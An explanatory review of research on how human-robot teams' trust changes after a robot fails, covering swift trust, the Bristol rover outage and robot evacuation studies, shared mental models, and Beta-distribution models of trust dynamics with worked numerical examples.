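# Shared mental models, communication and agreed procedures: do they keep trust steady when a robot teammate fails?

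## What does it mean for a team's trust in a robot to be stable?

A human-robot team consists of one or more people and one or more robots that work interdependently, each with a distinct role. It is one kind of human-autonomy team, a term that also covers software agents without a body. Engineers hope to use human-robot teams for dangerous work such as searching damaged buildings. Robots fail, however, and people who have seen a robot fail usually trust it less afterwards. The team may then stop using a robot that still works, or keep using it badly. Some researchers are looking for ways a team can protect itself through a shared understanding of the work and the robot, habits of communication, and procedures that members agree before anything goes wrong.

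In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) describe an experiment in which each of 22 participants searched a space of about 200 square metres with two rovers. The rovers patrolled the edge of the room until the participant called one over to help. In one condition, the experimenters cut communications so that the rovers stopped answering. Participants became more frustrated when a rover stood close by and did nothing. One remarked that a real gas leak would have been fatal, and added, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." This participant held the failure against the rover, although the fault lay in the communications link and not in the rover's decisions. Once the link came back, a real search team would have had to decide whether to keep calling that rover, turn to the other one, or search on foot.

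### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, gives a widely used definition of trust as the attitude that another agent will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. The searcher is in this situation, wanting to clear the building, unable to be sure the rover will come, and at risk of getting hurt if it does not. If the searcher had nothing to lose from the rover's absence, the definition would not apply.

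Lee and See divide trust into three judgements, following the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Ability is the skill to do the job, integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, and benevolence is having motives that match that person's own. For a machine, Lee and See translate these into performance (what it does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). A searcher might trust a rover's purpose but not its performance, believing that it was designed for exactly this work but doubting that it will arrive.

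A failure can damage some judgements of a robot more than others. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people at a university work with a real four-legged robot. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in store. In each task the robot first succeeded, then failed as scripted, then tried to repair trust by showing a sad face, apologising and asking for a second chance. After the failed delivery, ratings of its competence and consistency fell from the 70s to the low 50s on a 100-point scale, while ratings of its warmth fell only to the mid-60s. After the apology, warmth returned to the high 70s, but competence rose only to the low 60s.

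All of these are ratings, so they measure trust but not reliance. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and other factors also affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because the alternative is worse. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

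Naderi and colleagues also asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After one failure 90% said yes, and after two failures 63% did. Average trust ratings differed much less, at 65.2 at the end of the delivery task and 61.0 at the end of the counting task, though the comparison is rough because the order of the tasks varied between participants. The answers about another chance also show only what people said they would do. To learn whether a team's reliance is stable, researchers have to count how often its members call the robot, override it or do its job themselves.

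### The drop, the speed of recovery and the final level

A team's trust in a robot is more stable the less it falls after a failure and the more fully and quickly it recovers. To see how to measure these three quantities, suppose a searcher rates her trust in a rover from 0 to 100 after each of eight runs, and the rover stops responding during the third.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 (failure) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
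|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 70 | 72 | 48 | 55 | 61 | 65 | 66 | 66 |

The drop is 72 − 48 = 24 points. For speed, one can count the runs until half of the lost trust is back: half of 24 is 12, the halfway mark is therefore 60, and the rating passes it in run 5, two runs after the failure. The final level is 66, and the share of lost trust recovered is

(final − lowest) ÷ (before − lowest) = (66 − 48) ÷ (72 − 48) = 0.75.

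A smaller drop in trust can last longer. Another searcher might lose only eight points but never regain them, and it would be odd to call either person's trust simply the more stable.

Few studies can supply all three. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of how trust recovers after a robot refuses a request, notes that researchers typically measure trust before and after a mission and seldom during it. Here, surveys taken only after runs 1 and 8 would show a four-point fall and miss the collapse in between. The rover experiment also surveyed trust only before and after the mission.

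Naderi and colleagues measured trust repeatedly, and how fully it recovered depends on which rating is used as the baseline. Trust was 65.3 before participants had worked with the robot, rose to 76.5 after the successful delivery, fell to 57.0 after the failure and returned to 65.6 after the apology. The apology therefore recovered only 44% of the loss from the peak, but that was enough to bring trust back to its initial level. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and returned to 61.8, a recovery of 38%. Each session lasted at most two hours, so the study cannot show whether trust would have kept rising over days. It also did not measure a shared mental model.

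Average trust can also stay flat when people react in opposite ways. Among the five participants with the most favourable prior attitudes to robots, trust dipped only modestly after a failure. Among the five with the least favourable, the apology after the failed delivery lowered trust further. Groups of five are too small to prove much.

### When steady trust is a mistake

In 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See use the case to show what happens when trust does not match how well a system is working. The crew's reliance was stable, but it should have fallen when the system malfunctioned.

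Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Trust above that level, or overtrust, leads to misuse, where people rely on the machine when they should not, and trust below it leads to disuse, where people reject help the machine could have given. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) therefore argue in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* that designers should aim to calibrate trust rather than maximise it. They cite a 2005 review of ground robots in the field that put the typical time between failures at 6 to 20 hours, so complete trust in one of those robots would have been overtrust.

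Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A searcher who trusts a rover that answers 60% of calls about as much as one that answers 99% has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. If the rover loses its signal in basements, a well-informed searcher trusts it less on the way down the stairs and more on the way back up. Her trust ratings would change a good deal, and appropriately, because the rover's reliability changes too.

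Judging the invented series therefore requires knowing why the rover went silent. If its radio fails behind thick walls, a searcher who still rates it at 72 inside a concrete building has not learned from the failure. If the fault was a loose cable that somebody has since fixed, a rating that stays at 66 is too low. An experiment by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang, which Ososky and colleagues discuss, shows this kind of excessive distrust. When a diagnostic aid (software, not a robot) dropped from 100% to 80% reliability partway through, participants rated it as less reliable than did people whose aid had been 80% reliable throughout.

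How much trust a team needs also changes with the job. Webb and Hunt use the term "satisficing" trust for keeping trust good enough for the task. A team needs little trust in a slow rover mapping an empty building. With an unreliable drone flying near civilians, it would need more trust than the drone's reliability justifies. It may then be sensible for a person to take over more of the control, which lowers the trust required without anyone having to change their opinion of the drone.

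### Mental models, and what it is to share one

To judge how much to trust a rover, a searcher needs some picture of how it works. Psychologists call the internal picture a person uses to explain and predict something a mental model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews the idea from its beginnings in psychology to its use with machines. Mental models are simplified and often wrong in harmless ways. For example, people press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to. Mental models are also long-lasting, unlike situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening at the moment. A searcher's mental model might include the rule that the rover comes when called unless a thick wall blocks the signal, while knowing that the rover is behind a thick wall now is situation awareness.

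Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse extended the idea of a mental model to teams in 1993, while studying how expert human teams make decisions. Team members share a mental model when they have similar or compatible models of their work and of one another. They can then predict what a teammate will need and act on it, even when they cannot talk. The original scheme covered the equipment, the task, the teammates, and how the team interacts, including its roles and lines of communication. Later writers often reduce these to a model of the task (which rooms to search, what to do about a gas alarm) and a model of the team (who calls the rover, who steps in if it does not come). A robot fits the scheme awkwardly because, as Ososky and colleagues point out, it is both equipment and a team member.

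Team members can share a mental model that is wrong. Suppose two searchers answer ten questions about the rover. They give the same answer to nine, but each gets only the same four right. Their similarity is 90% and their accuracy 40%, and they will coordinate smoothly until the rover reaches a staircase that both wrongly believed it could climb. Similarity is enough for some matters, such as which side of a corridor to pass on, but beliefs about what the robot can physically do also need to be accurate. Andrews and colleagues report that in a field study of 71 military combat teams, the similarity of members' models predicted performance, and that other work links accuracy to performance too. These were all-human teams, and the outcome was performance rather than trust.

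*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out that shared mental models do not require everyone to know the same things, and in a team of specialists total overlap would be wasteful. The medic needs to know who can restart the rover, but not how to do it.

It is harder to settle what "shared" means when one member is a machine. For Andrews and colleagues, the shared model consists of the parts of each member's knowledge that lead to the same expectations. On that view, one could ask the person and the robot the same questions, such as "who goes first through the door?", and compare their answers without assuming that the robot thinks like a person. One difficulty is that most artificial systems have some model of their task but nothing that amounts to a model of their human teammates. Another is that when a robot's behaviour is fixed, only the person can adapt, so the similarity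 of their models depends on how accurately the person learns what the robot does.

A 2022 review found no experiment that had measured a shared mental model between a human and an artificial agent. One project had built a common model for several robots but had not elicited the human's model to compare with it. Another had asked people to rate how well they and a virtual agent understood each other. Measurement was difficult partly because many systems could not report what information they held. Robots that run on language models can now answer questions about this in words, but their answers may not match what governs their movements. According to *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams*, explaining a system to its users usually produces one-sided understanding, because the person learns about the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person.

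A claim that a team "shares a model" may mean that the human members agree about the robot, that one person understands the robot correctly, or that the person and the robot each predict the other. Only in the last case is the model shared in the full sense. Andrews and colleagues also warn that many experiments with human teams never measure the model. The experimenters give people joint training or a common display and assume that this produces a shared model.

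### Ad-hoc and established teams

An ad-hoc team is one whose members have not worked or trained together before the task. Members of an established team have done so, or at least share agreed procedures. They have usually seen the robot succeed and fail, been trained in what it can do, and have procedures for dividing the work and handling a breakdown. They also usually expect to work with the same partners again, which gives them a reason to find out why a failure happened rather than just finish the day's work. Members of an ad-hoc team have little of this and start from swift trust, a provisional trust based on roles, reputation and appearance.

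Webb and Hunt show that a team on a routine mission has time to prepare. Its members know which robot is coming, so the team can survey their trust beforehand, teach them how the robot makes decisions, and agree on when a human should take over. In an emergency with an unfamiliar robot, the team can't do most of this.

The labels "established" and "ad-hoc" can mislead in two ways. First, a fire crew that has worked together for ten years is established among its human members but ad-hoc towards a new type of robot. Second, experience, training, procedures and expected future contact tend to occur together, so comparing the two kinds of team cannot show which of these factors kept trust up. An experimenter has to vary one factor and hold the others constant.

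That kind of control is one reason researchers run Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the robot or agent and participants believe they are dealing with a machine. The hidden person can follow a script, fail at the same moment for every team, and show abilities that no available robot has. These studies can reveal how people react to a teammate they believe is autonomous. They are weaker evidence about shared mental models, because the person playing the robot understands the team as a human does. The four-legged robot in the brick-laying experiment was a real machine, but the experimenters also scripted its failures, including their timing.

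## What happens to trust when a robot fails someone who has just met it?

The 22 people who searched a room with two rovers had never worked with either machine and had only seen them work in a short demonstration. They still began the search expecting a rover to come when they called. Teams that form in an emergency often start this way, so their trust has to come from something other than experience of working together.

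### Swift trust

Organisational researchers first studied the problem in teams of people. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues argued in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (1996) that people who come together for a single job cannot wait for evidence about one another, so they rely on the information at hand, much of it about categories such as occupation. They expected trust to form faster when people deal with each other through their roles than as individuals. They also expected less trust where someone behaves inconsistently or where roles blur.

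These were theoretical propositions, based largely on earlier writing about temporary organisations, but they suggest why an early failure might damage trust. A rover that does not answer a call fails to do the main thing the searcher expected of it, and it has few past successes to offset the failure. A rover that answers one call and misses the next has failed half the time, compared with 0.5% of the time for one that misses a call after answering 199.

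Haring, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming*, extended the idea to robots. Their model has four components:

- Imported information is what people bring with them, such as stereotypes about a type of robot or the reputation of the organisation that supplied it.
- Surface cues are what people can observe at once, such as the robot's size, shape and speed.
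- Individual tendency is how readily a given person trusts in general.
- Environment covers the circumstances in which the team meets.

In *Advancing Human-Robot Teams*, Patel, Napoli and colleagues (2022) used imported information and surface cues to predict how much swift trust would form. They predicted high swift trust when people have heard good things about the robot and it resembles its human teammates, low swift trust when people have heard bad things and it looks different, and a medium level when the two factors conflict. In *Updating the paradigm*, Patel, Phillips and Lazzara (2022) described the effects of both factors as hypotheses they planned to test.

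Some related evidence suggests that people are not always more willing to obey a robot that looks human. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, showed 46 people videos of two unfamiliar robots, one partly human in shape and one a box on wheels. When the robot asked them to follow it out of a burning building, 93% said they would obey the human-like one and 79% the box. When it asked them to unplug another robot's internet cable, 66% said they would obey the human-like one and 88% the box. Some participants found the box cute and unthreatening, which made them more willing to unplug the cable but not to follow it out of the fire.

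The same researchers also asked 50 people online whether they would hand over an identity document if the robot requested it. 26% said they would when they were told nothing about who had deployed the robot, and 38% said they would if a specialist such as a security guard had deployed it. This fits the idea of imported information, although the answers were hypothetical and obeying a robot is not the same as trusting it.

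### The two-rover search in Bristol

Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) give the full account of the rover search in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*. They recruited 20 members of the public on the spot at a former department store in Bristol, and added a police officer and a firefighter. Fifteen of the 22 had no experience with robots, and the other seven had little. It was a Wizard of Oz study, in which two experimenters drove the rovers by remote control. No participant voiced suspicion of this in the interviews.

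Each participant played a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks after a fire, using a tablet to scan ten printed codes that stood for gas valves. Five valves were safe and earned one point each. For each of the five damaged valves, the participant had to call a rover and wait for it to point its camera for ten seconds at a second code near the floor. Each joint inspection earned five points, so 25 of the 30 available points depended on the rovers.

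For half of the participants, the experimenters cut communications from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet warned of a possible communications problem, then showed "Robot is unavailable" after each call while the rovers continued their patrol. This was an automation failure, meaning a fault in the equipment or links that the team uses. At the sixth minute, the tablet indicated that communications were back.

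After the search, trust was significantly lower in the group that had the outage than in the group without one. Milivojevic and colleagues also added two items to the standard trust questionnaire, on whether the robots "have integrity" and "act as part of the team". Ratings on both items fell in the outage group, and the change differed significantly from the change in the other group.

Searches in the outage group took 8 minutes 28 seconds on average, so participants filled in the second questionnaire about two and a half minutes after the rovers had started to respond again. Their ratings therefore show only the loss of trust that remained by then. Some of that loss may have been reasonable, because the link was down for over a third of the average search and nothing on the tablet suggested that it would stay up next time.

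The logs recorded an average of 12.4 messages to the two rovers from participants with a working link and 35.4 from those with the outage. The outage group's searches also lasted longer than the 6 minutes 15 seconds the other group needed, so the rate roughly doubled, from two messages a minute to about four. Milivojevic and colleagues hope that such counts could help a robot track its teammate's trust during a mission. In this experiment, though, much of the rise may have come from people pressing the button again because nothing had happened, which they might do whether or not they trusted the rover.

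People in the outage group also scanned more codes on their own, 6.4 compared with 5.3. They completed about 4.4 joint inspections compared with 4.9, but this difference was not significant. Milivojevic and colleagues suggest that participants cared enough about the task to go back and finish the joint inspections once the link returned. Reliance on the rovers recovered almost fully, while trust stayed lower. But only a rover could complete those inspections, so participants who no longer trusted the rovers still had to call one or give up the points.

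### How participants explained the silence

The interviews show that participants judged the rovers on the kinds of cues that swift trust relies on. One had assumed the university would not have brought the public in if the machine might fail: "You must have had faith in that machine." Another thought the rovers looked like well-made little Mars rovers, while a third dismissed them as toys. Some were sure one rover was much faster than the other, although the hardware was identical. Milivojevic and colleagues suspect people watched the rovers' movements especially closely because the rovers communicated so little.

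When the rovers stopped responding, participants had to guess why. Some blamed a signal fault, as the warning on the tablet suggested. Others thought the rovers were busy with something more important. A third group took offence. One participant, who felt entitled to give the orders, said, "I thought they were doing something selfish." Everyone in this half of the experiment experienced the same outage and messages, so the differences came from their own ideas of what the rovers were and whom the rovers should obey.

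Repeated failures could change how a person explained the rover's silence. One participant first blamed a communications error, or thought the rover could not handle two requests at once. After the third or fourth unanswered call, this person said, "I started to wonder whether there was an integrity issue." The participant now doubted the rover's willingness to help, not just its ability. Restoring the signal removes the reason for distrust if a person blames the radio, but not if they think the rover is selfish.

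Opinions on recovery varied too. Most people thought good communication or an explanation could repair trust, even after several failures. Some partly regained their trust once the rovers answered again. One person described going back to "half trust", now knowing that a rover could cut out for a long time. Others said the rovers' return to work had not repaired their trust at all. Milivojevic and colleagues did not compare an apology or an explanation with silence, so these remarks only suggest what might have helped.

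### Robot guides that lead people astray

The Bristol participants could not do the rovers' work themselves. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) gave people that option in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. In two online experiments, each participant had to find the exits of two maze-like virtual buildings, one after the other. Before each round, the participant chose whether to follow a simulated robot guide. Some guides went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. Others wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or led the person to a corner with no exit and stopped there. Wandering and stopping at a dead end are both autonomy failures, because the robot's own decisions caused them.

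In the first experiment, participants stood to lose a one-dollar bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the second, the researchers asked them to imagine an emergency they would survive only if they got out within a minute. After each round, participants reported whether they had trusted the robot when deciding to use it or not. The table shows changes only for people who followed the robot in the first round. In each experiment, 60 of these people had a failing guide and 30 had a good one.

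| | Bonus at stake | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 106 | 129 |
| Chose the robot in round 1 | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Change in reported trust after a failure | −53 points | −53 points |
| Change in reported trust after good guidance | −4 points | +3 points |
| Change in use after a failure | −30 points | −50 points |
| Change in use after good guidance | −17 points | −3 points |

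Most people were willing to follow a robot they knew nothing about, and one failure cut the share who trusted it by more than half. Use of the robot fell about as far as trust in the emergency, but fell less than trust when money was at stake. Of the 60 people whose guide had failed in the bonus experiment, 24 said they trusted it in the second round, but 42 used it again. Use of the good guide also dropped somewhat, and the remaining gap in use between good and bad guides was not statistically significant.

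Hindsight probably did not distort the trust reports much. It could have, because participants gave them at the end of each round, and a bad guide performed just as badly in the second round. But after the first round, when the guide had already failed, about 93% of those 60 people still said they had trusted it when they made their choice.

Robinette and colleagues found no significant difference between a guide that wandered and one that stopped in the wrong place, and concluded that the manner of failure does not matter. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two kinds of bad navigation, each seen by 30 people. The Bristol interviews suggest that a failure people blame on selfishness may damage trust differently from one they blame on a bad signal.

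The experiments measured the drop in trust but could not measure recovery, because no guide that failed ever improved. They also took place on home computers, where nobody was in danger.

### Why people use a robot they do not trust

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, set out conditions that a decision must meet before it counts as a decision to trust. The person must have an alternative whose outcome does not depend on the robot, and the three possible outcomes must rank in this order:

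follow and the robot guides well > go alone > follow and the robot guides badly.

In the bonus experiment, the researchers told participants that earlier players had typically earned about $1.00, $0.50 and $0.00 in these three cases. Suppose someone cares only about the money and thinks that the robot will guide her well with probability *p*. Following it is the better bet if

*p* × $1.00 + (1 − *p*) × $0.00 > $0.50,

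which means whenever *p* is above one half. After seeing the robot fail, she might put *p* at 0.55. She would then use it again, and she could also say quite honestly that she did not trust it.

About half of the participants ranked money as their main motive, and the rest were split between saving time and having fun. In the bonus experiment, 20 people used a robot guide again after it failed, even though they didn't trust it, and 12 of them said they did so out of curiosity. When a mistake costs only a few cents, people can act on that curiosity, so the choice to use a robot is a poor measure of trust.

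### The evacuation experiment

The same group found a much larger gap between a robot's record and people's behaviour when they used a real robot and realistic smoke. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, without telling them the study's true purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each person to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

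While the volunteer sat reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer could also leave the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs.

In the main experiment of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had just got lost. Across the main experiment and some smaller follow-up tests, Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of 29 people followed or stood by the robot after it had failed, and 13 of 13 followed it when it had not. In one follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit,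 and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

Wagner and colleagues had also run a virtual version in which a robot got lost on the way to a meeting and then offered to guide the person out during an emergency. Trust and willingness to follow both dropped sharply after the bad guidance, so the storyline does not seem to explain the difference from the online results. Something about the physical situation seems to have mattered, but the researchers do not know what. Perhaps people did not see getting lost on the way to a meeting as a sign of how the robot would do in a fire. Several participants dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. The Georgia Tech team also suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" to people under pressure.

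Another possibility is that participants did not see a choice. Many never noticed the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. If they saw only one way out, they were not comparing the robot with an alternative, so their decision does not meet Wagner and colleagues' own conditions for trust.

The participants' own answers did not settle whether they trusted the robot. When asked, 81% indicated that following it meant that they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people worked out this answer afterwards from what they had done. Weerawardhana and colleagues add that a question about trust may prompt people to give trust as their reason. In their own studies, they asked people why they would obey a robot, without mentioning trust. In the online study about the robot's owner, 94% said they would follow an unknown robot in a fire, and one typical explanation was "my only option is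 to follow".

Researchers still disagree about whether the evacuation experiment is evidence about the stability of trust. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, describes the group's work as showing that people tend to overtrust robots. Weerawardhana and colleagues think that following a robot out of a fire need not involve trust. On either reading, people may follow a faulty robot into a worse situation. Since many participants may not have seen an alternative, their behaviour is weak evidence that trust survived the robot's failure. The online emergency experiment is better evidence because participants chose explicitly between the robot and their own judgement, although the danger was imaginary.

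### The missing comparison

All of these people were new to their robots. The Bristol participants had been given a supervised demonstration, the online participants had seen pictures and examples of good and bad guidance, and the evacuees had followed their robot down a hallway. None of the experiments included a group that had trained with the robot for a week or agreed in advance what to do when it failed. The control groups in Bristol and online were just as new to their robots and differed only in that nothing went wrong.

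To find out whether a team's history protects trust, researchers would need to put strangers and established teams through the same failure and compare how much trust each group loses. Any difference would reflect the team's history and whatever came with it. The experiments here measured the loss only among strangers. An established team in Bristol might have recognised a dropped link at once and waited calmly, or it might have expected more of its rovers and felt more let down. The researchers also didn't measure whether participants shared a mental model with the robot or with anyone else. The Bristol participants' conflicting explanations suggest that they understood the rovers in very different ways, but nobody tested whether those who understood them more accurately lost less trust.

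## Why might a shared mental model make trust less fragile?

Suppose a search team knows that its rover's camera works badly in smoke, and the rover then gets stuck in a smoky corridor. The team's knowledge might protect its trust in four ways. Members half expected the failure, so it surprises them less. They know the cause, so nobody mistakes it for unwillingness. They can still trust the rover in clear air. They also know how to finish the corridor without it, so the failure disrupts the search less.

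One person with an accurate mental model could benefit in all four ways. If the whole team shares the model, its members can also quickly agree on what went wrong and who should step in.

### Expecting the failure

People compare what a teammate does with what they expected, and adjust their trust to reduce the error. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) bases its account of trust on this process. If someone expects the rover to struggle in smoke and it does, her prediction was nearly right, so she has little reason to change how much she trusts it.

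A robot can do exactly what it should and still seem to fail because the user expected something else. Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020) call this an "expectation failure" in *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*. For example, a robot might drive off mid-interaction because its battery is low. A user who knew about the battery rule would not see this as a failure. They score the impact of such an unexpected action on trust at 4 out of 4, above a hardware or software fault at 3, though these scores are their own estimates, not measurements.

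Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, tested the effect of forewarning in a driving simulator. Their second experiment had 47 participants, and for 23 of them the automated car malfunctioned partway along a motorway and stopped safely at the roadside. Twelve of these 23 had practised a malfunction beforehand and knew that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. The other 11 knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong.

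On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 in the uninformed group and from 5.75 to 5.67 in the informed group. The warning did not significantly lower trust at the start of the drive and made little difference by the end, when average trust was 5.96 in the uninformed group and 5.90 in the informed group. The warning seems to have removed a temporary dip, although the groups were small and Kraus et al. tested for a dip in each group separately. The experiment included a failure and measured trust over time, but each participant drove alone, so there was no team to share a mental model.

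Unrealistic expectations can also make a failure more damaging to trust. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on automation in cars, found that an idealised description of a system raised trust only at first. Once drivers encountered limitations they had not expected, their trust declined steadily.

### Knowing the cause

Ososky and colleagues distinguish trust in a robot's competence from trust in its intentions. People read intentions into even very simple movements. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people two triangles and a circle moving about a screen, and almost everyone described the shapes as living beings with purposes. In a later study, all but one participant used emotional words to describe how a robot vacuum cleaner moved. A searcher can therefore easily take a rover's silence as a refusal, as some people in Bristol did.

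If she blames the rover's motives, its return to normal work may not restore her trust. Consistent with this, Tolmeijer and colleagues report earlier findings that trust lost through unreliable behaviour can return after a consistent series of trustworthy actions, but never fully recovers if the behaviour was combined with deception.

The informed drivers received a warning, an explanation and practice together, so we cannot tell from their results which of the three helped. In the first experiment by Kraus et al., everyone practised a malfunction but nobody learned its cause. When the car malfunctioned again during the main drive, trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, at least as sharply as among the uninformed drivers in the second experiment. Having seen a failure before was apparently not enough to keep trust steady, and the explanation may have accounted for much of the benefit. The comparison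 is loose because the two experiments differed in other ways, including the game that people played while the car drove.

Knowing why a robot failed does not always protect trust, nor should it. If a searcher learns that the rover stopped because of careless programming that affects everything it does, they have good reason to trust it less.

### Covering for the robot

A team that knows what its robot cannot do can plan around those limits. When the rover stops in the smoke, one member takes over the corridor and another sends the rover to a clear room, so the search loses one minute instead of ten. Trust concerns situations in which people are vulnerable, so a failure that does little harm should also damage trust less.

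The evidence for this is indirect. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe an online survey by Brooks and others about failures of a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving taxi. People judged the faulty machine less negatively when it offered a way to get the task done, called in human help, or did both. However, this help came through the machine, not from teammates who already knew what to do.

Compensating for a failure can go wrong if only one teammate understands the problem. De Visser and colleagues describe a teammate who quietly makes up for a failure that the other has not noticed. The one compensating grows frustrated at getting nothing in return, and the frustration confuses the other, which makes matters worse. With a shared model, both would know that one was covering for the other.

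Sometimes nobody can cover for the robot. Ososky and colleagues point out that a person might do even worse than the robot at a subtask it does poorly, and that a soldier might always prefer to send a robot to a bomb, even when confident of being able to disarm it. A team that always steps in may also protect its mission but not its trust in the robot, because its members stop seeing whether the robot has recovered.

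### Confining the loss

If the rover fails in smoke, the failure is better evidence of how it will work in smoke next time than of how it works in clear air. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether people distinguish between tasks in this way. They ran two parallel experiments with 32 people. In one, participants watched a real robot with an arm pick up household objects or find its way around a room. In the other, they sat in a virtual-reality car that parked or drove itself.

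Each participant saw two tasks of the same kind, and the machine either succeeded at both or failed at both. Before and after, participants rated their trust in its ability to do three other tasks. Trust changed significantly more for tasks of the kind they had watched than for tasks of the other kind. After a robot failed to grip a cup, people lost more trust in its ability to grip a can than in its ability to drive to the door. But trust in the other kind of task changed too, so people only partly limited their loss of trust to the kind of task they had seen fail.

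A questionnaire about general trust in the robot hid much of this variation. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in the most similar tasks, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different kind. Soh and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should treat trust as a function of the task and its context, not as a single number.

Participants also sorted the tasks into the same categories without any training, so people who have never met may share a rough sense that gripping and navigating are different skills. They are less likely to know that a certain camera fails in smoke or that a certain radio fails behind concrete, and a team's shared knowledge could help there. The study did not test such conditions. It measured trust around a failure, but in individuals who watched only two demonstrations.

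### A model of how trust falls and returns

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a way to put numbers on these ideas. They describe a person's trust at any moment with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, fix its shape. Roughly, α is a running total of good experiences with the robot and β a running total of bad ones. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

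trust = α ÷ (α + β).

α grows by a weight *w*ˢ after each success, and β grows by a separate weight *w*ᶠ after each failure. The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before the first task.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable at flagging possible threats, and people rated their trust after every trial. The model used the first ten ratings and every tenth one after that to predict the rest. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most people *w*ᶠ was larger than *w*ˢ, so a failure counted for more than a success.

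The model does not fit everyone. Some people's trust swung widely throughout, and four people reported very low trust almost all the time. Better knowledge of the drones might not have steadied trust in either group.

A failure can lower trust more than a success raises it, even when the two have equal weights. With Beta(9, 1), where α = 9 and β = 1, trust is 0.90. If both weights are 1, a success raises trust to 10/11, or 0.91, while a failure lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82, so a large drop after a good record need not be an overreaction.

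If the robot's reliability *r* stays constant, trust settles in the long run at

*r* *w*ˢ ÷ (*r* *w*ˢ + (1 − *r*) *w*ᶠ).

For a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, with *w*ˢ = 1 and *w*ᶠ = 5, this person's trust would settle at 0.64, well below the robot's reliability. With *w*ᶠ = 2, it would settle at 0.82. Expecting a failure, knowing its cause and being able to cover for it might all work by lowering *w*ᶠ, but Guo and Yang did not vary what people knew, so they could not test this.

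### An illustration: smoke and clear air

Confining the loss of trust works differently because it requires a person to hold more than one belief about the robot. Guo and Yang's model has a single trust value for the whole robot, but it can easily be extended to give a person two. The numbers here are invented to show the logic.

One searcher has a single belief about the rover, Beta(9, 1). Another keeps separate beliefs for clear air, Beta(9, 1), and for smoke, Beta(2, 3), and expects to do 80% of the work in clear air. The rover then fails in smoke, and both searchers give the failure a weight of 5.

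| | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Single belief | Beta(9, 1) = 0.90 | Beta(9, 6) = 0.60 |
| Separate belief: clear air | Beta(9, 1) = 0.90 | Beta(9, 1) = 0.90 |
| Separate belief: smoke | Beta(2, 3) = 0.40 | Beta(2, 8) = 0.20 |
| Separate beliefs: average over the work | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80 | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76 |

The first searcher's trust falls by 0.30 and the second's by only 0.04. The second starts lower, because she already knew about the smoke, but ends higher. Her lower start explains only part of the difference. If the first searcher had also started at 0.80 and with as much total experience, at Beta(12, 3), his trust would still have fallen to 12/20, or 0.60.

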